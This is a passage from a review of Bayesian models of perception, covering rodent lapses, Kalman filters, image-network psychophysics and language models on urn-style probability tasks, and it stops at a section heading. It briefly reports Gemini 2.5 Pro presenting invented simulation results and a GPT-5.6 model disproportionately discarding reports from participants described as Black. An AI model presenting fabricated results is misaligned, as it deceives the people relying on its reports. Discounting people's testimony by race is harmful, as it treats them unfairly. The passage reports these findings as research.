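Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, argue that rats sometimes choose the less promising side to find out whether it has become more rewarding. Suppose a rat chooses "A" with probability 1/(1 + e^(-3D)), where D is the expected reward for "A" minus the expected reward for "B". If a correct answer earns one drop of water and the stimulus is obviously A, D is 1 and the rat answers "A" 95% of the time. A clearer stimulus can't raise D any further, so the curve levels off at 95%. It levels off at 5% on the other side, as if the rat guessed at random on 10% of trials.

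The exploration and inattention accounts predict different results when the experimenter doubles the reward for a correct "A". The exploring rat now answers "A" to an obvious A 99.8% of the time, but still answers "A" to an obvious B 5% of the time, because a wrong "A" earns nothing. A rat that guesses when inattentive should guess "A" more often, which would raise both ends of the curve. When Pisupati and colleagues changed the reward for one action, only the lapses associated with that action changed, as the exploration account predicts.

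Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*. They analysed choices from mice and people using a model that can switch between hidden states, each with its own choice curve. Mice had one engaged state, in which they relied heavily on the stimulus, and several biased states, in which they made many errors. A state typically lasted tens to hundreds of trials.

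Averaging over such states makes it look as if the mouse lapses. If a mouse is engaged on 80% of trials, always turns left on 10% and always turns right on another 10%, the combined curve runs from 10% to 90%. An ordinary lapse model fits this curve equally well but assumes that the errors are scattered at random. They actually come in runs, so the order of the trials can distinguish the two explanations. An analyst who ignores the order might wrongly conclude that a mouse had a poor prior throughout a session, when it had ignored the stimulus for part of the time.

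### Recovering the prior from choices

Even if an observer is perfectly attentive and uses one strategy, its prior, likelihood and loss function may be difficult to infer from its behaviour. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that different combinations of the three can produce behaviour that is impossible to distinguish with any amount of data. A model is identifiable if enough data from an experiment would determine its parts. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) gives an example in which responses fall short of the true value, either because the person expects small values or because the loss function penalises overshooting more than undershooting. When the method infers both from the responses, its estimates of the prior's mean and of the asymmetry in the loss function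 are strongly correlated, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

Measurements at several noise levels can separate the effect of a prior from the effect of unequal penalties for errors. One person might have a log prior that falls by 0.2 for every unit of the stimulus, and be penalized equally for overestimates and underestimates. This person's posterior is a bell curve centred on the best estimate, x - 0.2σ². A second person might have a flat prior but be penalized 1.4 times as much for an overestimate as for an equally large underestimate. This person's best estimate is the point with 42% of the posterior below it, or x - 0.2σ. At σ = 1, both people underestimate every stimulus by 0.2, so no amount of data at this noise level can distinguish them. At σ = 2, the first person underestimates by 0.8 and the second by 0.4.

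In *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, Wei and Hahn (2024) proved that, for both estimation and two-choice tasks, the data can in principle determine the prior and the sensory encoding if the loss function is known, even if the experimenter knows neither in advance. An unknown loss function can be confounded with the prior, but data from several levels of either stimulus noise or the observer's internal noise can separate the two. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2025) supports these conclusions with simulations and existing behavioural data, and finds that reliable recovery often requires more than one noise level. These results are more optimistic than the earlier warning, but many published experiments used only one noise level.

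Varying the noise cannot separate the effect of a prior from that of a payoff. At every noise level, a prior of 80% for A shifts the criterion by the same amount as a fourfold reward for a correct "A". To separate them, the experimenter has to change the payoffs or the frequencies of the cues and measure how the criterion shifts.

The proofs also assume a Bayesian observer and establish which one it is. An analyst could still fit a prior to the choices of someone who used the quadratic rule that fitted best in the attention experiment. Fernandes uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. An observer can come close to the Bayesian solution with a shortcut, as the mice do when they average their own choices. Findling and colleagues could identify that shortcut because it fails predictably after an error.

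## Sensor fusion, image networks and trained agents as observers

Researchers have to infer the priors and sensory noise of people and mice from their choices, but in some machines an engineer has written both into the program. The best-known example is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and which navigation systems use to combine predictions with noisy sensor readings. Other machines, including neural networks, learn from examples without anyone specifying a prior. Since about 2017, researchers have tested these networks with methods from psychophysics.

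### One step of a Kalman filter

Suppose a sensor reports the tilt of a slowly drifting platform. After the last reading, the filter's estimate was 2 degrees, with a variance of 0.5. The engineer assumes that drift between readings adds a variance of Q = 0.5. The prediction for the next reading is therefore still 2 degrees, but its variance is M = 1. The sensor's noise has variance R = 1, as in the running example, and the new reading is 3 degrees. The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction K, called the gain:

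new estimate = 2 + K(3 - 2), with K = M/(M + R) = 0.5

The new estimate is 2.5 degrees, and its variance is (1 - K)M = 0.5, the same as before the step, so the next reading will also have a gain of 0.5.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for K by MR gives (1/R)/(1/M + 1/R), which is the sensor's share of the total reliability. The gain is therefore the reliability weight derived earlier, with the sensor and the prediction as the two sources. After each reading, the filter widens the posterior to account for drift and uses it as the prior for the next reading.

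The weights are only as good as the assumed variances. Suppose the sensor's true noise variance is 4, but the filter still assumes 1 and uses a gain of 0.5. Over many readings, the variance V of its errors settles where

V = (1 - K)²(V + Q) + K²R

which gives V = 1.5. A filter with the correct R would use a gain of 0.30 and have an error variance of 1.19, so the wrong assumption makes the typical error only 12% larger. The filter's stated confidence is much further off, because it still reports a variance of 0.5, a third of the true value. An engineer can detect the mistake by comparing readings with predictions. The differences should have a variance of M + R = 2, but their actual variance is V + Q + R = 6.

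A wrong assumption about the drift can do more damage. If the engineer assumes the platform never moves (Q = 0), the gain falls from 1/3 at the first reading to 1/100 at the 98th. If the platform then tips by 10 degrees, the next reading moves the estimate by only about 0.1 degrees, a failure engineers call divergence.

### Image networks when the signal weakens

An image network learns to name objects from a large set of labelled photographs, usually ImageNet. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested three such networks from 2012 to 2014 (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) against small groups of people. Each image belonged to one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle, so random guessing gives 6.25% correct. People saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, then clicked on a category.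 In separate experiments, Geirhos and colleagues varied the contrast and the amount of random noise over eight levels each.

At full contrast, people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were right on 91 to 94% of trials, and AlexNet on 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, while VGG-16 did about as well as people and was the only one still above chance at 1% contrast.

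Noise produced a much larger gap between people and the networks. A moderate amount (a width of 0.1 on the experiment's scale) lowered people's accuracy from 81% to 75%, but it lowered VGG-16's from 90% to 44% and AlexNet's from 70% to 19%. People's accuracy fell to 46% only at a width of 0.35, while the networks fell to about that level at widths between 0.06 and 0.10.

With heavy noise, the networks each gave one answer for most images. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images, and VGG-16 answered "dog" for more than 60%. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a maximiser with no useful evidence should always choose the category with the highest prior. But Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks' answers did not match how often each category appeared in the training photographs. The favoured category also usually changed with the type of distortion,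 and a prior should not depend on whether an image is noisy or faint. They suggest that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. If so, the networks resemble the Kalman filter with the wrong R, which gives a bad sensor as much weight as a good one.

### An agent in a simulated laboratory

At DeepMind, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a virtual psychology laboratory for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their agent, UNREAL, faces a simulated monitor in a 3D game world and answers by turning its gaze to a target. It can't be given instructions, so, like a monkey, it has to learn the task from the rewards.

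In one task, the agent had to report the orientation of a ring with a gap. Its accuracy rose with the ring's size along an S-shaped curve similar to a person's. But the agent needed larger rings than the person, even when the person viewed the same coarse 84-by-84-pixel image. When the contrast varied instead, the agent did worse than the person at moderate contrast and better at the lowest levels.

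The agent's and the person's curves were very similar for patterns in which pairs of dots suggest concentric circles. Both reached 75% correct at about the same level of added noise, and both failed when each pair had one black and one white dot. But with moving dots, the agent stayed at chance no matter how many moved in the same direction. Its measurements of motion may have carried no information (a d' of zero), or it may never have learned which answers earned a reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest training it in stages, as experimenters do with monkeys. All the human curves came from one member of the research team, so small differences between the curves mean little.

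Tests in the laboratory also showed that UNREAL learned faster about large objects than small ones. When a large object worth one point appeared beside a smaller one worth two, the agent tended to settle on the large one. Leibo and colleagues then enlarged the centre of the agent's view, loosely imitating the sharp central region of the human eye, and its scores improved on all eight levels of a laser tag game.

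The image experiments and Psychlab measured how much signal the networks needed. Neither varied how common each answer was, so they did not test whether a prior would shift the networks' criterion.

### Shape against texture

An image in which two sources of evidence conflict can show which one a network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture in the style of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters across the whole image.) They made 1,280 images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, all of which four networks had identified correctly. Ten people and the four networks then named the category of each image. The researchers told the people that there was no right answer and did not mention shape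 or texture in the instructions.

The shape score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 96%, AlexNet 43%, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%. Another group of people, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still leaned towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture nearly useless for identifying the object. Its shape score was 81%, so the original network's preference for texture came from its training photographs rather than its design. The retrained network also handled most distortions better, including noise but not blur, and came close to human performance on them without having trained on any.

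*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion that the original networks relied mainly on texture, and points out three problems with the test. The repainted images carried over some of the texture source's colours and contours. The texture also filled the background, which gave it more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

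Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts, such as a wheel or an ear. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail while preserving edges. The table shows each observer's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy with intact images.

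| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 depended most on the shapes of small parts. Modern training removed much of this dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results were close to people's. Some other networks still depended heavily on small parts. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

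Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, so a network that recognises small bottle shapes would count as following texture. A weakness of the shuffling test is that it adds artificial edges between the pieces.

A network's shape score can rise because the network gets better at recognising shapes or because it gets worse at recognising textures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network earns credit only if it names both, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

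The best of 86 networks came close to human performance, while a ResNet-50 scored 17%. Two networks of the same type, with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, scored 24% after training on category labels and 78% after training on images paired with text. Training on repainted photographs greatly raises the shape score but barely changed the results on this test. Doshi and colleagues therefore conclude that the shape score is a poor measure of how well a network uses the arrangement of parts.

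*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn what images of each category look like, rely on shape much more than older image networks do. It also finds that the preference for shape varies greatly between kinds of object.

### Why a fixed preference is not reliability weighting

In Ernst and Banks's experiment, people gave vision less weight as the experimenters made it less reliable. A shape score measures a preference for shape, but not whether that preference weakens as shape becomes less reliable.

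In the running example, suppose the shape indicates cue A with noise of 1, and the texture indicates cue B with noise of 2. As with the eye and the finger, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined noise is 0.89. The weighted sum averages 0.6, so a Bayesian observer with equal priors follows the shape on Φ(0.6/0.89), or 75%, of trials. An observer that always uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 follows the shape equally often.

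If the texture becomes clearer and its noise falls to 0.5, the best weights reverse. The Bayesian observer then follows the shape on 9% of trials, while the observer with fixed weights does so on 77%. Distinguishing the two observers therefore requires testing at more than one level of clarity.

The repainted images do not even hold clarity constant. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show an unrecognisable keyboard with an elephant's texture. People asked to name the texture in such images gave answers that agreed poorly. The paper also points out that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Its replacement test uses clearer images and scores shape and texture recognition separately. This better measures what a network can recognise, but a test of reliability weighting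 would also have to degrade one source in steps while keeping the other constant.

Repainting the photographs made texture unreliable across the whole training set, so the retrained network relied on it less. A Bayesian observer would instead adjust the weight it gives texture for each image, based on how reliable texture is in that image.

### Networks that learned to weight by reliability

*Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2017) showed that small networks can learn to make this adjustment. Their input was the activity of simulated sensory neurons, whose reliability changed from trial to trial. After each training trial, the networks received the true stimulus or category, but never a probability or any information about the correct weights. The nine tasks included combining two sources, judging whether two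 signals have a common cause, and Kalman filtering. Performance came close to the optimum on all of them.

Training on correct answers alone pushes a sufficiently flexible network towards the Bayesian answer, because that answer minimises the average penalty for errors. When the penalty is the squared error, the best output is the posterior mean, as it is for any observer. In a two-category task, if an input comes from cue A 88% of the time, the usual penalty is lowest on average when the network outputs 0.88.

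Orhan and Ma also tested networks outside their training range. In one test, they trained a network on two sources that were always equally reliable, either both weak or both strong, then presented combinations in which one source's neurons were up to five times as active as the other's. After only 50 training examples, the network's typical error was 11% above the optimum, and its weights correctly shifted towards the more reliable source.

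This was easier because, in these simulations, a more reliable source produces more neural activity. In the simplest case, the best estimate is the average of the neurons' preferred stimuli, weighted by their activity. A source with five times the activity then automatically gets five times the weight, and the same rule works for combinations that are new to the network. Noise in a photograph doesn't simplify the task in this way, because it adds detail instead of weakening the signal. However, the networks also came close to the optimum with two kinds of input in which reliability did more than scale the activity.

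Orhan and Ma also compared a network with a monkey on a task like Denison's, in which two categories have the same centre but different spreads. They trained the network on the monkey's sequence of trials and tuned its learning rate to match the monkey's progress. Early in training, a boundary that varied quadratically with the noise best described both sets of choices, and later a linear one did. Approximate rules like these, which also fit slightly better than the Bayesian model in Denison's attention experiment, may therefore be a sign of incomplete learning. But people learned faster than the networks, perhaps because the experimenters had described the categories to them beforehand.

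The review *Representations of uncertainty* notes that some of the most successful networks do not represent a full posterior, but argues that having one makes it easier to adapt to a new task. If a correct "B" starts to earn four times as much as a correct "A", an observer with a posterior only has to subtract log 4 from the log odds, whereas a network that has learned only which answer to give would need retraining. Orhan and Ma found that their networks retained information about uncertainty even when the task required only a single estimate. When they froze a trained network's internal layer and connected it to a new network with a third source, the combined network gave all three sources nearly the right weights.

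### A preference for simpler explanations

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared people and networks on a task in which a Bayesian observer should favour the simpler explanation. Participants saw ten dots scattered around a hidden centre and had to say which of two shapes contained that centre. In one version, the shapes were a point and a line.

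The line is the more flexible explanation because the centre could be anywhere along it. Suppose the line is one unit long and each dot has noise of 1. Suppose also that the part of the line nearest to the dots' average position is its middle, and that the point is the same distance away. The middle of the line then fits the dots as well as the point does. But the Bayesian observer averages the likelihood over all positions on the line, and most of them fit less well. The line's average likelihood is 70% of the point's, so with equal priors the probability of the point is 1/1.70, or 59%.

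People favoured simpler shapes, sometimes too strongly. On a scale where 0 means no preference for simplicity and 1 is optimal, the average with the point and the line was 4.7. Piasini and colleagues then asked a new group which shape was closer to the middle of the dots, a task where favouring the simpler one only causes errors. That group still averaged 2.3.

They also trained 50 networks on each version of the task. The networks that had to find the shape containing the hidden centre learned a preference for simplicity that was close to optimal, and they were more accurate than people. Those that had to find the closer shape showed almost no such preference.

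Piasini and colleagues conclude that the preference is a general part of human decision-making, while the networks acquire it only when training rewards it. But the networks trained extensively on correct answers, while people had a short practice session and then received feedback only after every 100 trials. The networks were also built around VGG-16 for this one task, so the result does not show how large general-purpose models would behave.

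## Language models choosing between two urns

Someone who misjudges a tilted line may have seen it poorly or may have used what they saw badly. A problem stated in words and numbers takes away the noise in perception. If the experimenter says how likely each answer was beforehand and exactly what the evidence is, any error lies in the reasoning. Psychologists have given people such problems since the 1960s, usually with balls or marbles from urns, and a language model can take the same test from the same instructions. (Models that look at pictures face perceptual noise again, which the next section covers.)

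In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), Mu, Rawat and colleagues reanalysed four such experiments on people and gave the same tasks to three generations of ChatGPT.

### Six balls from one of two cages

The main task comes from the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether. Cage A holds four marked balls and two unmarked ones, while cage B holds three of each. The experimenter picks a cage at random, with a known probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 for A, and draws six balls from it, putting each one back before the next draw. The participant sees the six balls and says which cage they came from.

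Suppose the prior for A is 1/3 and four of the six balls are marked. Cage A produces this result with probability 15 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)², or 0.329, and cage B with probability 15 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.234. The likelihood ratio is 1.40, and its logarithm is 0.34. Adding the prior log odds of -0.69 gives -0.35, which corresponds to a 41% probability for A, so the better answer is B. Someone who ignores the prior gets 58% for A and chooses A.

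The number of marked balls corresponds to the measurement in the tilt experiment. Each marked ball multiplies the odds for A by 4/3 and each unmarked ball by 2/3, so swapping an unmarked ball for a marked one doubles the odds. The prior odds of 1/2, 1 and 2 also differ by factors of two, so the best criterion moves by one ball from one prior to the next. A is the right answer with at least five marked balls when its prior probability is 1/3, at least four when it is 1/2, and at least three when it is 2/3.

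### Separating beliefs from choices

An answer of "B" does not reveal how probable the participant thought B was. Mu and colleagues therefore model each answer in two steps, which they call a structural logit model. The participant forms a belief:

belief log odds = β0 + β1 × log-likelihood ratio + β2 × prior log odds + error

Under Bayes' rule, β0 is 0, both weights are 1 and there is no error. A nonzero β0 is a standing preference for one cage. If β2 is smaller than β1, the participant neglects the prior, which psychologists link to the representativeness heuristic, or judging by how closely the sample resembles each cage. If β2 is larger than β1, the participant gives the sample too little weight relative to the prior, which psychologists call conservatism.

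The participant then turns the belief b, the probability they give to A, into a choice:

P("A") = 1/(1 + e^((1 - 2b)/σ))

Here σ is the noise in the decision. When σ is close to 0, the participant maximises. As σ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. Errors in the belief and noise in the choice both make answers more random and are hard to tell apart in two-choice data, so Mu and colleagues set the belief error to zero when they analyse choices.

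They measure performance by decision efficiency, the participant's chance of naming the right cage divided by the best achievable chance. When the three priors are equally common, a Bayesian names the right cage 70% of the time. Someone who ignores the prior but makes no other mistake is right 67% of the time, an efficiency of 96%. The measure is lenient because a bias mostly changes the answer when the two cages are almost equally likely.

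The model fitted the data from 221 Californian students best with three groups. The table gives each group's estimated weights and noise, and how often it would wrongly choose A in the worked case.

| Group | Share | β1 (sample) | β2 (prior) | σ | "A" in the worked case | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglects the prior | 51% | 3.43 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 55% | 95% |
| Close to Bayesian, noisy | 20% | 0.99 | 1.43 | 0.75 | 39% | 82% |
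| Close to Bayesian, less noisy | 29% | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 10% | 98% |

In the two near-Bayesian groups, the prior has the larger weight, but the difference is within the margin of error. The students who neglected the prior did much better than the noisy group, although the noisy group's beliefs were closer to Bayes' rule. According to the fitted σ, a student in the noisy group who was certain which cage was right would still name the other one 21% of the time, compared with 3% for a student who neglected the prior.

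People do not always neglect the prior, though. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, 55% of participants stated probabilities that gave the prior too much weight. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter, traces the equation with two weights to Grether's work in 1980. It shows a meta-analysis of urn experiments in which the weight on the prior was slightly below 1 and the weight on the sample was clearly lower. The chapter explains this by assuming that it takes effort to move a belief away from the prior. If λ is the penalty for that effort, the best compromise uses a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the sample, so a λ of 0.25 would lower the weight to 0.8.

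### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

In Holt and Smith's task, one colour makes up two thirds of the balls in cage A and one third of those in cage B. Participants see zero to four draws and report a probability P that the cage was A. The computer then picks a random number U between 0 and 1. If U is below P, the participant wins a prize only if the cage was A. If U is P or higher, they win the prize with probability U. The chance of winning is (1 - P²)/2 + P × (probability of A), which is highest when P equals the participant's actual belief. Mu and colleagues counted a report above 50% as a choice of A.

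| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Smith's task: efficiency | 96% | 75% | 93% | 99% |
| Holt and Smith's task: choices that match Bayes' rule | 87% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| Six-ball task: efficiency | 97% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Six-ball task: choices that match Bayes' rule | 82% | 59% | 78% | 86% |

The models' written reasoning also gives some indication of where they went wrong. A newer model, o3-mini, graded 500 answers from each model in the six-ball task, and the researchers checked 50 from each model by hand. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior in 82% of its answers and miscalculated the likelihoods in 70%. In one answer it treated 8/729 as larger than 1/64. GPT-4 almost never ignored the prior but still miscalculated the likelihoods in 68% of its answers, compared with 14% for GPT-4o.

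Many of these errors did not lead to a wrong choice, because a wrong posterior can still lie on the correct side of 50%. GPT-4's posterior was wrong in 72% of the graded answers, but only 14% of its choices disagreed with Bayes' rule. GPT-4o sometimes calculated the posterior correctly and then chose the wrong cage. In one case it calculated a probability of 2,612,736/4,200,459, or 62%, for cage A and chose B.

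GPT-3.5 scored 75% in Holt and Smith's task, which is too low to be explained by neglect of the prior alone. If all combinations of prior and number of draws were equally common, a participant who ignored the prior but was otherwise perfect would score about 94%, and someone tossing a coin would score 71%, not far below GPT-3.5. The correct posterior explained less than 1% of the variation in the probabilities GPT-3.5 reported, compared with 64% for people and 88% for GPT-4o.

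### Good choices from wrong beliefs

When both correct answers pay the same, the choice depends only on whether the person believes the probability of A is above or below 50%. Someone whose β1 and β2 both equal 3 triples the log odds. In the worked case, this person gives A a probability of 26% instead of 41%, and correctly chooses B. Tripling the log odds never changes their sign, so this person makes the same choice as a perfect Bayesian in every case.

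Overconfidence can change a person's choice when the rewards are unequal. If a correct "A" pays $2 and a correct "B" pays $1, A is the better choice whenever its probability is above 1/3. At the true probability of 41%, A is worth 83 cents on average and B 59 cents, but the overconfident person believes the probability of A is 26% and chooses B.

The same construction applies to any wrong belief. The rewards set a threshold for choosing A, and if a belief differs from the true posterior, some set of rewards puts the threshold between them, so the belief leads to the worse choice. Mu and colleagues use this argument to prove that only exact Bayesian beliefs, acted on without noise, give the best choices for every set of rewards. They consider this important for language models because errors have different consequences for the different people who use a model's probabilities.

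Accurate probabilities are also of little use if the model does not act on them. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models how confident they were about open questions from a prediction market and then let them bet. In many cases the bet did not go in the direction of the stated belief. The models' beliefs also often got worse after they received extra information.

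### What written reasoning changes

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most newer models can write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) measures the effect of this reasoning by switching it on and off. In the study's simulated laboratory, a model must identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt contains the prior and the probability distributions needed to interpret each experiment. The model chooses up to six experiments and states its posterior after each one.

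Without reasoning, none of the five models tested came close to the correct posterior. The newer ones often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, the probability on the true class was more than 30 percentage points lower than it was for an exact Bayesian observer that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three recent open models calculated the posterior almost exactly, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, identified the protein as well as the exact Bayesian did.

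A harder version of the task had no closed formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its posteriors were close to correct.

Mu and colleagues also forbade written reasoning in some of their tests, and their main results held. The two findings are compatible if rough calculation is enough for choosing between two cages but not for listing eight probabilities.

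Reasoning helps models less with choosing what evidence to gather than with using it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studied the two separately, using a game with four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in any round, and then names the biased button.

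A green light is much stronger evidence than a red one. Three reds from one button raise the probability that it is the biased one from 25% to 66%, but a single green after that lowers it to 28%, because the biased button shows green only a tenth of the time.

Guiomar and colleagues compared each player with two artificial ones. The first saw the same lights as the player but always named the button with the highest posterior probability, so the gap between its success and the player's measures the loss from poor inference. The second named buttons by the same rule but chose its own presses, using a nearly optimal strategy that an algorithm had learned through trial and error. The gap in success between the two artificial players measures the loss from poor sampling.

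The 46 people named the right button in about 61% of games, as did the best language model, GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of people scored about seven percentage points higher. Extended reasoning improved the models mainly by reducing inference losses, and the best models matched or beat people at inference. Extended reasoning had only a modest effect on sampling, where skilled people remained clearly ahead. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap in sampling may have narrowed since.

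A fitted model of the players' memory suggests how reasoning helps. In this model, a player keeps a share of the accumulated evidence after each round and adds the new log likelihoods. A player who keeps 80% per round gives evidence from five rounds ago only a third of its proper weight. A player can also give early evidence too much weight. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and then button A. The small open model gpt-oss-20b continued to favour C with little reasoning but switched to A with more. Strong models kept nearly all the evidence at its proper weight, and their final choices were close to maximising.

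### When nobody states how reliable the evidence is

Newer models mostly get the arithmetic of the two-urn problem right. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and instructed them to use Bayes' rule. Nine of these ten configurations combined the prior with the evidence correctly to within rounding. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose belief after the first chip was typically off by 0.17 in log odds.

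The models made larger errors when they had to estimate a number that the prompt left out, the reliability of another participant's report. After seeing one chip, the model was told what colour the participant reported for a second chip. If two thirds of the chips in each urn match that urn's colour, red or blue, a chip that the model sees directly shifts the log odds by log 2, or 0.69. If the participant tells the truth with probability q, a red report has probability (1 + q)/3 under the red urn and (2 - q)/3 under the blue one. The report therefore shifts the log odds by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, when q = 0.8, the actual value in the experiment, and by 0 when q = 0.5.

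Models often discarded the report by choosing exactly 0.5, and how often they did so depended on how the prompt described the participant. At high reasoning effort, the smaller of the two GPT-5.6 models discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. In the remaining cases, it rated the Black participants as slightly more reliable, at 0.85 against 0.81, so an analyst who looked only at those cases would miss the disadvantage. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report.

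More reasoning widened the gap in discarded reports. In a comparison that also balanced the participants' gender and status, the gap for the same GPT-5.6 model grew from 21 percentage points at low effort to 39 at high effort. A warning that reports are sometimes wrong also widened it. Showing the model after each round whether the report had been true, and scoring its estimates, helped. Within twelve rounds, the difference in trust fell below 0.02 in four of five configurations. Like the Kalman filter with the wrong sensor variance, these models apply the correct formula to a poor assumption about the evidence, and feedback allows them to correct that assumption.

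### Is learning from examples Bayesian?

Users of language models usually do not state a prior or a likelihood. The prompt contains a few examples, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and disagree about whether it amounts to Bayesian inference.

The case in favour starts with the models' training task, which is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the training text contained many lists of balls, half of the lists drawn from cage A and half from cage B, but never mentioned the cages. After four marked balls in six, the probability of A is 58%, so the best prediction that the next ball is marked is 0.58 × 2/3 + 0.42 × 1/2, or 59.7%. This is the Bayesian answer, and minimising prediction errors pushes a model towards it, as with Orhan and Ma's small networks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language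 Models* (2025) argues more generally that ideal next-token prediction uses everything in the earlier tokens that bears on the next one. Filbry and colleagues trace the idea that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference to Xie and colleagues in 2022, and note that networks trained specifically for such problems approximate Bayesian inference.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models' predictions have the martingale property. A Bayesian's predictions must have this property, whatever the prior, if the order of the data carries no information. It means that a Bayesian cannot expect to change their mind in a known direction. In the example, the predicted chance of a marked ball rises from 59.7% to 60.9% if the next ball is marked and falls to 58.1% if it is not. Weighted by how likely each outcome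 is, the two new predictions average 59.7% again. Falck and colleagues found violations of the property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Others have looked for a middle position. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that models behave like Bayesians only on average over the possible orders of the examples. Six balls are the same evidence whether the marked ones come first or last, but a model may respond differently to the two lists. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) repeated the martingale test with ordinary multiple-choice questions, for which the researchers could calculate the model's exact probability for each answer. They had the model answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted in the early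 rounds, which again violates the martingale property.

Evidence from stated probabilities is similarly mixed. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events and checked whether a bettor could exploit the answers. Someone who gives two exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that returns at most $1. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half the sets of answers were exploitable for nearly all the models and rules tested. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, which suggests that the models can follow the rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models are more consistent with Bayes' rule, even when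 trained only on next-token prediction.

Incoherent answers may still come from a Bayesian process. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that models deviate from the rules of probability in much the same ways as people do. When models are asked repeatedly about the same event, their answers vary most for moderate probabilities, as people's do. The paper proposes that implicit Bayesian inference explains both patterns.

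Part of the disagreement is about how close to Bayesian a system has to be. The martingale property is an exact requirement, so with enough data even a small, consistent drift counts as a violation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* argues that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly resembles it, because the deviations are informative. Most of the students in the six-ball task would also fail an exact test, and Mu and colleagues could distinguish neglect of the prior from noise by measuring the students' departure from Bayes' rule.

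## Language models judging sizes and combining text with images

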